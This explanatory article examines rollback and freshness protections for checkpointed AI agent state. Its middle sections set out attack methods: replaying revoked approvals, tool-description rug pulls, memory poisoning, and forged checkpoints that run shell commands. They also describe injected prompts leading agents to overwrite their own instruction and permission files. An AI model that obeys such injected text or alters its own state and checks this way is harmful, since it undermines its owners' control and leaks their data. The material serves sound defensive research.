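# Freshness guarantees for restored or checkpointed AI agent state

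## What a saved agent state holds, and why a valid signature does not show it is current

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model picks an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model so it can pick the next one. An agent may work on one task for hours or weeks, so most agent software can save the agent's state and restore it later. A checkpoint is a saved copy of some or all of that state, and restoring means loading a checkpoint and continuing from it. A freshness guarantee is evidence, at the moment of loading, that the loaded state is the latest one the agent committed and not an older one that was once correct. Without that evidence, whoever controls the storage can make the agent resume from an older state, including permissions its owner has since withdrawn. Security researchers worked on the same problem for ordinary programs before there were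 agents, under the name state continuity, which is the guarantee that a computation resumes only from the state it last committed.

### What an agent keeps, and why

The conversation is the obvious part of an agent's state. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that carry state from one session to the next, add task lists, permissions, credentials, open commitments, audit records and the conditions under which the agent acts unprompted. Some of these records grant powers. A cached credential can keep access open long after the user meant it to lapse, and a stored preference can silently fill in the arguments of a tool call. An old copy of such a record can therefore bring back a power that someone has taken away, at least where the agent's own record decides the matter. (A token that the issuing server has cancelled stays cancelled.)

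People checkpoint agents mainly to avoid starting again. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a long run accumulates results and outside effects that are hard to reconstruct, and cites a 2026 survey of enterprises in which 79% of respondents had reversed something an agent did. LangChain, which develops the agent framework LangGraph, gives further uses: a person can inspect and approve a step while the agent waits, a conversation can continue the next day, and a developer can replay a run from the middle to find a fault. Checkpoints also make it easy to undo a coding agent's changes. Cline's *Checkpoints* recommends letting the agent edit files without asking each time, because the user can always go back.

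### Three kinds of checkpoint

Wu and colleagues examined twelve systems and sorted them by recovery boundary, the set of components that a checkpoint restores. Some systems save only the framework's own record of the run, some save the project files, and some save an entire virtual machine. Parts of the agent outside the boundary may keep their present state, restart from an earlier one, or get their state from another source. Restoring a checkpoint does not roll back systems outside the agent, such as a mailbox or a payment service.

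LangGraph, which belongs to the framework group, represents an agent as a graph whose nodes are model calls or tool calls. It runs the graph in super-steps, each of which executes all the nodes then due. At every super-step boundary, a component called the checkpointer saves the accumulated messages and results, along with which nodes run next. A graph with two nodes in a row leaves four snapshots: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. To resume, an application supplies the ID of the thread (one execution history), and LangGraph loads that thread's latest snapshot. If the application names an earlier snapshot instead, LangGraph reruns all the later nodes, including their model calls and API requests.

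A setting controls how soon LangGraph writes a snapshot. In Python, "sync" finishes each write before the next step starts, "async" writes while the next step runs and may lose a checkpoint in a crash, and "exit" writes only when the run ends. In JavaScript, "sync" is weaker. According to LangChain's JavaScript guide, *Checkpointers*, later steps can proceed before earlier writes have completed, so LangGraph can still lose the most recent checkpoints in a crash. The latest stored state may therefore lag behind the latest state the agent reached, even without an attacker.

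The same lag can occur in CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents with assigned roles. By default, it writes a checkpoint whenever a task finishes, as a JSON file or optionally into an SQLite database. CrewAI describes these automatic writes as best-effort. If one fails, the software logs the failure and continues the run. The checkpoint holds the configuration, the agents' memory, the outputs so far and the event history. On restore, CrewAI rebuilds the team from the checkpoint rather than from the developer's current program, and skips completed tasks. The checkpoint leaves out guardrails (checks on a task's output) that the developer wrote as functions, and they do not run after a restore.

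Coding agents more often save files. Hermes, a general-purpose agent from Nous Research, commits the project to a shadow Git repository, separate from the user's own, just before it writes a file or runs a recognised destructive command such as `rm`, at most once per directory in each turn of the conversation. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, the feature has been off by default since version 2 because most users never needed it. Wu and colleagues describe the rollback command as restoring the files in the chosen snapshot, but by default it now skips any file that the user has edited since Hermes last wrote it, and a full restore requires `--all`. Either way, Hermes also undoes the last turn of the conversation so that the agent's context matches the files.

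Cline, a coding agent that works inside a code editor, creates checkpoints by default, committing the project files after every tool use. Users can restore the files, the conversation, or both. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, creates a checkpoint at each user prompt and keeps file snapshots for the hundred most recent checkpoints. These snapshots cover edits Claude makes with its file-editing tools. Anthropic notes that a rewind in its developer kit, which is built on the same idea, does not undo a shell command's changes to a file unless an editing tool had also modified that file in the main conversation.

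E2B rents out sandboxes, isolated cloud machines in which an agent can run programs, and its checkpoints capture the most state. When the developer's code requests a snapshot, E2B briefly pauses the sandbox, captures its files and memory, including running processes, and then lets it continue. A restore starts a new sandbox from the snapshot, and the same snapshot can be restored any number of times. Two agents that continue separately from the same saved state are a fork, which matters for freshness because each can treat itself as the only continuation. The developer can also choose E2B's "filesystem" mode, which leaves out the memory. Even a full snapshot covers only the sandbox, so restoring it does not undo an email the agent has already sent, and a mismatch between restored and unrestored parts can itself cause failures.

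### Digests, seals and attested hardware

A digest is a short hash, such as the 32 bytes that the SHA-256 function computes from a file of any length. Changing one letter of the file changes the digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 digest, so in practice the digest identifies the file's exact content. The holder of a private key can compute a digital signature from the digest, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the private key was used to sign exactly this content.

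Sealing a state means storing it under authenticated encryption, which hides the content and makes decryption fail if anyone has altered it. Sealing does not stop anyone from deleting the sealed file or replacing it with an earlier one. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose *ElephantAgent* system protects an agent's context, assume an attacker who can roll back or delete sealed snapshots but cannot change them unnoticed. LangGraph's checkpointers offer optional encryption, which has the same limit because the same key decrypts both old and new checkpoints.

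A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose memory the host machine's operator is not supposed to read or change. Intel TDX and AMD SEV protect the memory of a whole virtual machine this way. But Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues observe in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) that the data a program keeps between runs lies outside the TEE and may outlive the program.

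Remote attestation lets a remote verifier find out what runs inside a TEE by having the hardware sign a statement about the loaded software and its configuration. To rule out a recording of an old statement, the verifier first sends a nonce, a random value used once, and the hardware includes it in what it signs. A correct nonce shows that the hardware signed the statement after the verifier's request, but it doesn't show that the program's state is current. A program that has just loaded a month-old state from disk can return a valid attestation with a fresh nonce, because the statement identifies the software and not the data it loaded afterward.

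### Genuine, latest, harmless

Suppose an agent pays invoices, and version 41 of its state contains a rule that invoices from a certain supplier need no approval. The owner withdraws the rule, and the agent commits version 42. The program signs a digest of each version together with the version number, so both versions have valid signatures. An attacker who kept a copy of version 41 then puts it back in storage.

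The signature check on version 41 still succeeds after version 42 is created, because it uses only the public key, the signed text and the signature, and none of these has changed. The version number in the signed text does not help, since 41 is the correct number for that state and the loading program has no information that version 42 exists. Inspecting the content also fails, because everything in version 41 was legitimate when the agent wrote it. Jin and colleagues stress that a filter searching for malicious text has nothing to flag in this kind of replayed memory, and their experiments with stale memory support this.

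Being genuine, being the latest, and being free of harmful content are therefore separate properties of a restored state, and a state can have some of them without the others.

| Restored state | Genuine | Latest | Free of harmful content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 42 as the agent committed it | yes | yes | yes |
| Version 41, put back in place of 42 | yes | no | yes |
| Version 42 with a payment rule that an attacker inserted | no | no | no |
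| Version 42, into which the agent had copied a malicious instruction from a web page | yes | yes | no |

Restoring version 41 and inserting a rule into the stored file are both out-of-band attacks, in which someone changes the agent's state outside its normal operation. Jin and colleagues also count the case in which a tool provider rewrites a tool's description after the user has approved it. The instruction from the web page is an in-band attack, which arrives through the agent's ordinary work as a prompt injection (text that a model treats as a command). The agent then saves it to its own memory. An attack called MINJA, which Jin and colleagues cite, doesn't need a doctored page, because it plants records in an agent's memory through normal user queries alone. A freshness check does not defend against in-band attacks, because the poisoned version 42 is the latest state and even a perfect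 check would confirm it as such.

### Why no check on local data can help

Adding another record to the same disk cannot repair the signature scheme. To see why, let D be the entire content of the agent's local storage at start-up, and let A(D) be the program's decision to accept or reject D.

On Monday the storage is D₁, with version 41 as the latest state. The agent restarts for a harmless reason and must accept D₁, or honest restarts would fail, so A(D₁) = accept. On Tuesday the agent commits version 42, and the storage becomes D₂. On Wednesday the attacker overwrites the storage with D₁ and restarts the agent. The program reads D₁ and computes A(D₁) again, so it accepts version 41. A program that rejected D₁ on Wednesday would also have rejected it on Monday, when it was current.

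The obvious repairs all fail for this reason. A file that records the highest version number goes back to 41 along with everything else. A log in which each entry contains the digest of the previous one becomes shorter, but its remaining links still verify. Random numbers drawn at start-up contain no information about what happened on Tuesday. If every version has a new encryption key, the same problem applies to wherever the program stores the current key. Even a trustworthy clock is of little use. It can show that version 41 is two days old, but the current state of an agent that was idle for two days would be just as old.

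The argument assumes that the attacker rolls back all of the local storage; if only some files are rolled back, the program may detect that they do not fit the others. It also concerns restarts, because a program that keeps running still has the latest state in memory. But Jin and colleagues and Burke and colleagues both assume an attacker who can crash the protected program at any moment, forcing it to read the disk again.

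In the database layout that LangChain recommends for custom LangGraph checkpointers, for example, the latest checkpoint of a thread is the row with the highest ID. Anyone who can delete the newest rows can therefore choose which older checkpoint becomes the latest. A crash can create a related ambiguity. If it happens before a run's first checkpoint reaches the disk, the store looks exactly as it would if nobody had ever started the thread. LangChain advises developers who need to tell the two cases apart to record the start of the run outside the checkpointer.

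The same advice holds against an attacker, but "outside" has a stricter meaning. The program needs an anchor, which is a record of the latest state's version or digest, kept where the attacker cannot roll it back. At start-up, the program compares the restored state with the anchor and refuses to continue if they differ. Jin and colleagues conclude that the anchor has to be off the host machine, but strictly it only has to be beyond the attacker's control. A counter in a tamper-resistant chip may work even in the same machine as the disk, while a remote database does not work if the attacker has its administrator's password. The first versions of Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE, included trusted counters, but Burke and colleagues note that most recent TEEs do not, so a system built on those has to get its anchor from a separate device or service.

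### Attack or undo

Every product described above lets someone return to an earlier state on purpose. In a rollback attack, the attacker makes a system resume from an authentic but older state that the system treats as the latest. In an authorised rollback, a permitted person orders the return and the system records it. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* describes an example of the authorised kind in a service for building applications with an agent. One click returns the project files, the conversation and the agent's memory to a chosen checkpoint. The database is rolled back only if the user selects it, and the user can still move forward to the later checkpoints as long as they make no new changes.

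An authorised rollback and an attack may restore identical bytes, so a check that looks only for old content cannot tell them apart. Burke and colleagues criticise earlier state-continuity systems for treating every return to old data as hostile, which left administrators no protected way to withdraw a faulty release. In their own system, a rollback is a new step in the history that somebody declares, a policy permits, and a tamper-evident log records. If the invoice agent used this system, returning from version 42 to the content of version 41 would create version 43, and the anchor would move to 43. An attacker who copies the version 41 files back into place restores the same payment rule, but the anchor stays at 42.

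## How attackers use an agent's own old state

To make an agent resume from an old state, an attacker needs a copy of that state, a way to replace the current state with it, and a time when the agent will load it. Attackers with very different kinds of access can do this, some without accessing any files themselves.

### Who can bring an old state back

The operator of the host machine or its storage has the most control. Jin and colleagues assume that this attacker can read and change any unencrypted data outside the TEE, replay or delete sealed files, and crash the agent. The operator cannot forge signatures or read the TEE's memory, but these limits depend on the TEE. On a machine without one, the operator can rewrite the agent's program and has little need for old states.

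An intruder with file access can read and write the agent's stored state but does not control the machine. Jin and colleagues say an intruder could get this access through poorly protected files on a user's device or through exposed databases. They cite a DeepSeek database containing chat histories, which the security company Wiz found open in January 2025. The intruder can copy files and write them back a month later. If the files are signed or sealed and the intruder can't get the keys, the intruder can do little except replay or delete them. An old file may not take effect until the agent restarts, but some files can take effect sooner. DeepSeek Harness, an open-source program for running agents, rereads its instruction file whenever the agent's file tools access the project, so an old copy can take effect in the middle of a session.

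*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack by a malicious employee who needs no file access because the product has a rewind feature. The employee returns the agent to an earlier checkpoint and gives it new instructions. The agent again holds the credentials it held then, such as a manager's single-use approval, and has no memory of having used them. The employee can choose among the checkpoints the product keeps, but cannot change their contents or erase an outside server's record that an approval has been used. A freshness check is a weak defence here. If the system permits the employee to rewind, it also updates the anchor to match the restored checkpoint, so the check succeeds. At best, the system's log shows afterwards who ordered the rewind.

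Zheng and colleagues also consider an attacker who runs an outside service that the agent calls as a tool. The attacker can't access the checkpoints or choose which one the framework restores, but can send a malformed reply that crashes the agent just after it has done something irreversible. The framework then restores a checkpoint from before that action. A payee can use this to make the agent pay twice. The restored checkpoint may well be the newest one, in which case it would pass a freshness check.

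### Restoring a revoked approval

Jin and colleagues constructed a scenario in which an organisation's coding agent reads standing instructions from AGENTS.md, a text file in the project. Reviewer-A, which belongs to an outside vendor, and Reviewer-B, which is internal, can both review a patch for security flaws. Both are Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, programs that offer tools to agents through a common standard. They offer the same review tool with an identical description, so the agent must rely on AGENTS.md to know which service it may use.

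Version 1 of AGENTS.md lists Reviewer-A as approved. The organisation later replaces it with version 2, which withdraws that approval for confidential data and restricts embargoed patches (fixes that must stay secret until a set date) to Reviewer-B. An attacker who kept a copy of the earlier local state stops the agent, restores that copy, including version 1 of AGENTS.md, and lets the agent resume. A user then asks the agent to submit an embargoed patch to the currently authorised service. The agent reads version 1, sees that Reviewer-A is approved, and sends the patch there. The patch contains a canary, a unique string that identifies it, and the attack counts as successful if Reviewer-A receives the complete patch.

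Nobody in this sequence gives the agent a malicious instruction. The user makes a proper request, the organisation wrote the file, and the agent follows it correctly. Blocking network access to Reviewer-A would have prevented the leak, but it would also have stopped the agent from using the vendor for ordinary patches, which version 2 does not forbid.

### The unprotected agent and five defences

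Jin and colleagues ran this rollback against DeepSeek Harness without extra protection and against five published defences. For comparison, they ran a "rug pull", the attack through a changed tool description. An outside review service registers a harmless description and, once the user approves it, adds a hidden directive to copy any internal notes from the user's request into the patch the agent submits. The attack succeeds if a canary in such a note reaches the service.

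Each system went through ten fresh trials of each attack, all with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The table gives the number of trials in which the content leaked.

| System | What it does | Rug pull | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Harness | no added defence | 5 | 10 |
| MemLineage | signs memory entries and tracks their origin | 10 | 10 |
| A-MemGuard | compares lines of reasoning drawn from memory | 10 | 7 |
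| MCP tool pinning | stores a hash of each approved tool description | 0 | 10 |
| ACE | checks where a plan would send data before running it | 0 | 10 |
| Tool Result Parsing | extracts only the needed data from tool results | 8 | 10 |

Their own system, ElephantAgent, compares the agent's context with a record kept off the machine and leaked in none of the trials.

MemLineage failed for the same reason as the signature check on the invoice agent: the signatures on the old entries are still valid.

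Tool pinning stopped every rug pull because the changed description no longer matched its hash. In the rollback, the attacker restored the hashes along with the old policy, and every comparison succeeded. Jin and colleagues cite this as an example of a reference that rolls back with the state it should protect. They are right, but the attack doesn't really depend on restoring the hashes. Nobody changed a tool description in the rollback, so up-to-date hashes would presumably have matched too. The revoked approval was in AGENTS.md, which tool pinning does not cover.

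ACE derives its plan from trusted input and then checks the plan's data flows. This check blocked the rug pull. A replayed AGENTS.md probably counts as trusted input, and version 1 allows a flow to Reviewer-A. Tool Result Parsing removes injected instructions from tool results, but the old policy didn't come from a tool and contained no injected instruction.

A-MemGuard uses a language model to judge whether the agent's memories are consistent and safe to act on. In three trials, that model happened to judge the old policy unsafe for the task and returned no memory, so the patch did not leak, but it could not detect that the policy was out of date. For the unprotected agent, Jin and colleagues credit the model's alignment, its trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, with blocking half of the rug pulls, but it blocked none of the rollbacks. A model may flag a hidden order to copy internal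 notes as suspicious, but it has no similar reason to flag an outdated approval, which looks like any other.

Ten trials per cell is a small sample. At the 95% confidence level, ten leaks out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69%, and seven out of ten with anything from 35% to 93%. The trials therefore don't establish that A-MemGuard helps against a rollback. Sample size matters less for MemLineage and tool pinning, because an old signature verifies every time.

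The test has other weaknesses that are harder to quantify. Jin and colleagues used one scenario for each attack and only one model. They designed the scenarios themselves and were testing rivals of their own system. For MemLineage they used a third party's implementation because the original code is unreleased. Three defences also leaked more often under the rug pull than the unprotected agent did. Differences in the surrounding software might explain this, so it would be rash to conclude that these defences make an agent less safe. The rollback result is easier to believe because it agrees with the general argument that no check on local data can reveal a complete rollback. It shows that the five defences don't cover this attack, but it is little evidence of how well they do what they were designed to do.

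### Replaying a checkpoint and forging one

A replayed checkpoint contains state the agent really wrote, but an attacker who can forge checkpoints can choose their content freely. *From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), a Check Point Research report, shows how this could lead to remote code execution in LangGraph.

The attack began with an SQL injection, in which text from a user ends up running as part of a database command. LangGraph's function for listing past checkpoints accepts a filter, for example to show only one user's checkpoints. The version for SQLite databases pasted the names of the filter's fields directly into the query. An attacker could send a field name with a quotation mark that ended the quoted text early, followed by their own SQL. With the command `UNION SELECT`, they could add a row containing a fake checkpoint to the query's results. The fake checkpoint was never in the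 database, so someone inspecting the stored rows afterwards would not have found it.

LangGraph then decoded the invented row like any other checkpoint. Its checkpoints used msgpack, a binary format that LangChain had extended to rebuild Python objects during decoding. The data could specify a Python module, a function in it and an argument, and the decoder would import the module and call the function with that argument. If the attacker specified the `os` module, its `system` function and a shell command, decoding the checkpoint ran that command on the server.

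The attack worked only if the application ran on the developer's own servers with the SQLite checkpointer and let users control the filter. Porat found the same kind of injection in the Redis checkpointer. LangChain's managed cloud service uses PostgreSQL and was not vulnerable. Check Point Research reported the flaws in November 2025. LangChain broke the chain in December by fixing the SQLite injection, then fixed the Redis injection in February 2026 and the msgpack decoder in March.

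Forgery and replay need different defences. Signing each checkpoint would have exposed the forged row, provided LangGraph verified the signature before decoding, which is when the damage happens. Signing would not expose a replay, and LangChain's patches don't prevent one either.

A freshness check can also catch forgeries, since a forged state does not match the digest in the anchor. But it wouldn't work for the function that Porat attacked, which returns old checkpoints on purpose. To catch forgeries there, the program needs a trustworthy digest of every past checkpoint, not only the latest.

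### When the agent makes the change itself

An attacker who has no file access and no software flaw to exploit may still be able to get an agent to damage its own state. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run on a user's own machine and keep their memory, instructions and configuration in ordinary files. In a self-state attack, the attacker injects a prompt through something the agent reads, such as a document or a web page. The agent then alters its own files, using permissions it needs for legitimate updates.

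The agent may overwrite, add or delete content. It may also remove the permission to read a file, and some programs then treat the file as missing and continue with default settings. Changing a few bytes can be enough, such as switching a setting from false to true. An agent could also overwrite version 2 of an instruction file with version 1. If the system commits this as a normal update, the old content becomes the latest state, and a freshness check accepts it.

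Chen and colleagues ask how much the operating system can do about such changes. Let π(x) be the information an access policy uses to decide whether to allow an operation x, namely the user account, the file, the kind of operation and some metadata. If an attack a and a legitimate update ℓ have π(a) = π(ℓ), a policy that uses only π must allow both or block both. Like the argument about local storage, this argument does not apply to a defence with more information, such as the content of the change or the agent's current task.

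The researchers tested the policies on a Linux machine with a simplified version of the agent OpenClaw. They tried six ways of changing its memory file: overwriting it, appending to it, emptying it, deleting it, renaming another file over it, and restoring write permission before overwriting it. Making the file read-only stopped the first three. When the administrator account also owned the file, the agent could no longer restore write permission, but it could still delete the file or rename another one over it, because those operations depend on the directory's permissions. Renaming is a convenient way to put an old copy in place, so making the file read-only does little to prevent a rollback. Three stricter mechanisms (Linux's immutable flag, AppArmor and Landlock) blocked all six operations, but they also rejected an update the operator had approved.

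Detection involved a similar trade-off, between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms. Chen and colleagues collected 55 attack runs and 60 ordinary runs. In 35 of the attacks, an injected prompt led the model to write the malicious content, and in the other 20 the researchers carried out the operation directly under the agent's account. AIDE, which compares files before and after a run, detected 52 attacks but also flagged 32 ordinary runs, in all of which the agent had legitimately updated its own state. STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls, detected all 55 attacks but flagged 58 of the ordinary runs. A decision tree trained on features such as the size and timing of writes raised three false alarms, but it could evaluate only 23 of the attacks and detected 15 of those.

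In all 21 attacks and 21 matching harmless runs, the logs had enough evidence to identify the file and establish that the agent had changed it, but not to determine whether the change was legitimate. Chen and colleagues suggest making updates to the agent's state a separate step, for example by sending them through a trusted program that decides on each one, but they did not build or test such a program. Their error rates may not apply to other agents, because they tested only one implementation on four types of work, which they chose for contrast and not as a representative sample.

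Recovery worked reliably when the backups were out of the agent's reach. If the agent's own account could write to them, an attack that also destroyed the backups made recovery impossible. Backups under a separate account survived the same attack, and the researchers restored the exact original files in all eight further attacks they tried. Someone still has to choose which backup to use, because a recent one may already contain the malicious change and an older one lacks legitimate work done since. In ordinary sessions, the agent typically changed one of its state files, but the average ranged from 0.15 to 2.09 files depending on the type of work, so the amount of work lost by going back varies widely. An attacker who can restore protected backups can also return the agent to a genuine old state, so the permission to restore them needs as much protection as the files themselves.

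## Counters that cannot be turned back, and what happens when the machine crashes

The simplest anchor is a monotonic counter, a hardware-stored number that software can raise but never lower. The program raises it at every update and writes the new value into the saved state. After a restart, a saved state is out of date if its number is lower than the counter's.

### The basic scheme

Burke and colleagues describe a procedure that several state-continuity systems have in common. Let S be the state, H a hash function and c the counter's present value. If the state consists of many files, the program hashes each file and then hashes the list of results, so that a single digest covers all of them. To commit a new state, the program

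1. computes the digest h = H(S),
2. raises the counter from c to c + 1,
3. seals the pair (h, c + 1) and writes it to ordinary storage together with S.

To restore a state, the program

1. loads S and its seal, checks that the seal is authentic, and reads the pair (h, n) from it,
2. reads the counter's present value c,
3. continues only if H(S) = h and n = c.

In the invoice example, version 41 is sealed with the number 41. When the owner withdraws the payment rule, the program raises the counter to 42 and seals version 42 with that number. If an attacker then restores version 41's files, the seal is authentic and the digest matches, but the seal's number differs from the counter's, so the program stops. The earlier argument against local checks no longer applies, because the decision now depends on the counter as well as the disk. The program accepts the disk content D₁ while the counter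 is at 41 and rejects the same content once the counter reaches 42.

The scheme only works if the sealing key stays inside the TEE, since anyone who has the key can seal version 41 again with the number 42. The program must also be able to authenticate the counter's reply, or the host could answer "41" in its place. Finally, the attacker must not be able to swap the counter for another one that is also at 41. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024), a system that protects the files of programs running under Intel SGX, prevents this by tying the counter device to a key during initial setup.

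The check runs when the program starts. An agent restored from a full memory snapshot, like those E2B takes, resumes mid-run and does not repeat the check. It would have to read the counter again before any action that matters.

### A crash between two writes

Raising the counter and writing to the disk are separate operations on separate devices, and the machine can fail between them.

Suppose the program raises the counter to 42 first, as in the steps above, and the power fails before version 42 reaches the disk. After the restart, the newest state on the disk is version 41 but the counter is at 42, so the program does not continue. Nobody can repair this, because version 42 no longer exists and the counter can't go back. Brandenburger, Cachin and colleagues (2017), in *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*, point out that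 the program then wrongly reports an attack by an honest server, because it can't distinguish a crash from an attack.

The other order is to store version 42 first, sealed with the number 42, and raise the counter afterwards. If the program keeps version 41 until the counter has moved, an honest crash does little harm: the counter still stands at 41, version 41 matches it, and the agent has lost one update. (If the program has already overwritten version 41, it is locked out again. Hartono and colleagues report that CRISP cannot start after a crash at this point.)

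But a malicious host operator can exploit this order. The operator lets the program write version 42, copies it, and cuts the power before the counter moves. The program restarts from version 41, receives different input, and writes a different version 42. After a few rounds, the operator has several authentic version 42s. In one, the agent has processed the owner's message withdrawing the payment rule, and in another, the operator withheld that message. The operator runs the first version until the counter reaches 42 and the owner receives a confirmation, then crashes the machine and supplies the second version. The restored agent passes the check because its version number matches the counter, but it still has the payment rule.

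*Ariadne* (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) lists three requirements for a complete solution. First, an attacker must not be able to present a stale state as fresh. Second, once the program has accepted an input, it must either continue with that input or never advance. Third, a loss of power must never leave the program unable to resume. Raising the counter before storing the new state breaks the third requirement, and storing the state first breaks the second.

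### Memoir and the need for a deterministic program

Parno, Lorch and colleagues, in *Memoir*, a system published in 2011, replaced the number with a summary of every request the program has received. The summary starts at s₀ = 0, and each request rₙ changes it to

sₙ = H(sₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ),

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. A small protected memory holds the latest summary, and every snapshot of the state has the summary that led to it as a tag.

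To process request 42, ordinary software first saves snapshot 41 and the request r₄₂ to disk. The protected program then writes s₄₂ to the protected memory before executing the request. If the machine crashes during execution, snapshot 42 is lost, but snapshot 41 and r₄₂ are still on disk. After the restart, the program computes H(s₄₁ ‖ r₄₂), confirms that it matches the protected summary, and executes the request again. An older snapshot or a different request gives a different hash, so the attacker can't use the recovery to change what happened.

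The program records a request before executing it so that an attacker can't exploit differences in response time. Suppose a password checker takes longer when the password is wrong. If the program executed the request first, an attacker could try a password, wait until a correct one would have produced an answer, and cut the power if none came. The failed attempt would not be recorded, so the attacker could keep guessing without limit.

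Memoir's security depends on the repeated execution giving exactly the same result as the first, because otherwise the attacker could learn something new from it. Parno and colleagues therefore require the protected program to be deterministic, and they address the three usual causes of variation. The current time enters as part of the request, random numbers come from a generator whose seed is part of the saved state, and Memoir does not support programs with several threads.

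An agent driven by a language model doesn't meet this requirement if the model call is part of the execution. Models usually generate text partly at random, and a hosted model can answer the same prompt differently even with that randomness turned off. Tool results also change between calls. An attacker could read the agent's reply, delete the new snapshot, claim that the machine had crashed, and rerun the same request. If the model approves a doubtful invoice in 5% of runs, 45 replays give a 90% chance of at least one approval. The summary would match each time because the request never changed.

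Parno and colleagues don't discuss language models, but their treatment of time suggests a way to handle them. The program around the model can be deterministic if each model reply and each tool result enters it as a separate request. The reply becomes part of the summary before the program acts on it, and a replay uses the recorded reply instead of querying the model again. To prevent the host from inventing replies, the program would have to verify where each one came from, for example by ending the encrypted connection to the model provider inside the TEE. The host could still drop a reply before it is recorded and force a new query, but with an encrypted connection it could base that choice only on the reply's length and timing.

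### Ariadne

Ariadne, by Strackx and Piessens, meets all three requirements with less hardware. It changes only one bit of permanent memory per update, which they describe as the theoretical minimum. At least one bit must change, because otherwise the memory would look the same before and after the update, and a program reading it could not tell which state is the latest. An ordinary binary counter often changes more than one bit; for example, going from 41 (101001) to 42 (101010) changes two. Counting through the bit patterns in a different order, such as a Gray code, changes exactly one bit each time, which helps in cheap devices whose memory wears out quickly.

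Burke and colleagues adopt Ariadne's defence against an attacker who collects several versions numbered 42. After any crash, the recovery procedure raises the counter by two, from 41 to 43, so a version 42 that the attacker saved before the crash can never match. According to Burke and colleagues, the Ariadne paper proves that this step is necessary.

Ariadne doesn't remove the difficulty with language models. Brandenburger and colleagues group it with Memoir among the schemes that work only for deterministic operations, which the program can repeat with the same output. The double increment alone doesn't require determinism, but its guarantee is weaker. In Burke and colleagues' system, a crash before the commit returns the program to its previous state, and it may then do something else. An attacker can't keep an unwanted result for later use but can discard it and force another attempt.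 How useful that is depends on how much the attacker can learn before the commit. Parno and colleagues rejected a two-phase commit, in which the program prepares a result and then makes it final in a second step, for this reason. An attacker who sees the size of the encrypted result, or how long it took to produce, can decide whether to allow the second step.

### One increment per run

Raising the counter at every update is slow and wears out the hardware. *Trust Management as a Service* (Gregor, Ozga and colleagues, 2020) describes PALÆMON, a system that raises it only once per run. PALÆMON is a service that runs inside an SGX enclave, a protected area of memory. It attests applications, gives them their keys and passwords, and keeps the current digest of each application's files. An application sends PALÆMON a new digest whenever it closes or synchronises a file, or exits. PALÆMON saves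 the digests in an encrypted database, and only this database needs a counter.

The database contains a version number v, and the hardware counter has the value c. Suppose both are 7.

1. At start-up, PALÆMON checks that v = c and exits if they differ.
2. Before it accepts any request, it raises the counter to 8 and checks that the result is exactly v + 1. A higher value means that a second copy is running, and PALÆMON exits.
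3. It then serves requests and updates the database as often as necessary, without touching the counter.
4. At an orderly shutdown, it finishes the open requests, sets v to 8 and exits.

Any copy of the database that an attacker makes during the run contains v = 7 and will never pass the check, because the counter has moved to 8. Gregor and colleagues measured 13 increments per second with SGX's own counters. An application that kept a count in a file protected by PALÆMON could update it about 100,000 times as fast.

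The design that makes PALÆMON fast also keeps it from restarting after a crash, because the database still contains 7 while the counter stands at 8, as if someone had restored an old copy. Gregor and colleagues accept this and treat every crash as an attack. They argue that the service runs on well-maintained machines with backup power, and that after an unplanned outage another instance has to take over anyway. They left combining freshness with availability to later work.

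PALÆMON can apply the same rule to applications. In strict mode, an application may restart only if it sent its final digest when it last exited. Otherwise, a group of people named in its security policy must decide which state to trust by approving a new digest. Gregor and colleagues claim protection as strong as the hardware counter's for this mode only.

The scheme suits a small service that rarely fails better than it suits an agent. An agent needs its checkpoints most after a crash, which is the one event it cannot recover from without help under this scheme. It might be more sensible to run the agent outside strict mode, where it can crash and restart, and have a separate, stable service keep its digests, though the protection would be somewhat weaker.

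Memoir has a faster variant that makes a similar trade-off. During a run, it keeps the summary of requests in a register of the TPM, a security chip found in many computers. Software can add to the register but can't set it to a chosen value, and a reboot clears it. A shutdown routine then condenses the summary into permanent memory. This takes two permanent writes per boot, and Parno and colleagues expect the chip to last more than 136 years at that rate. The routine also runs when the operating system crashes, but it needs a battery to run in a power cut. To guard against an attacker who cuts the power, the program sets a warning bit in permanent memory at the first request. If it later finds the bit set and the register empty, it does not start. The variant saves 17 of the 76 milliseconds that the protection adds to each request.

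### Speed, wear and availability

Hartono and colleagues compare three kinds of hardware counter. The third is the replay-protected memory block (RPMB), a small area in common flash storage chips that accepts only writes authenticated with a key installed once. The last column of the table is calculated from their usage limits.

| Counter | Time to raise | Time to read | Usage limit | Lifetime at one update every ten seconds |
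|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 80–250 ms | 60–140 ms | 1.05 million | about 4 months |
| TPM | about 25 ms | about 15 ms | 300,000 to 1.4 million | 5 weeks to 5 months |
| RPMB | 20 ms | 3.8 ms | 4.3 billion | over 1,300 years |

The figures for SGX and the TPM come from older papers and differ between them. A TPM that takes 25 milliseconds per increment could do 40 increments per second, but Gregor and colleagues cite about 10. Parno and colleagues note that the TPM specification of their day required only one increment every five seconds. Instead of the counters, they used the chip's general permanent memory, which tolerates about 100,000 writes and would wear out in less than 28 hours at one write per second. Hartono and colleagues simulated the RPMB counter in CRISP's performance tests, using the values in the table.

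Speed is hardly a problem for a single agent, because a model call often takes several seconds and even the slowest SGX counter would add only a quarter of a second. Wear matters more, since an agent that commits after every step would wear out an SGX or TPM counter within months. Raising the counter once every few updates makes it last longer but leaves the newest updates unprotected until the next increment.

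A machine running a thousand agents, each updating once every ten seconds, needs 100 increments per second, more than any of the three counters can deliver one at a time. Memoir lets many programs share one protected memory location through a manager program, which keeps a table of how many requests each program has executed. This saves space but not time, because every request to any program also changes the manager's state.

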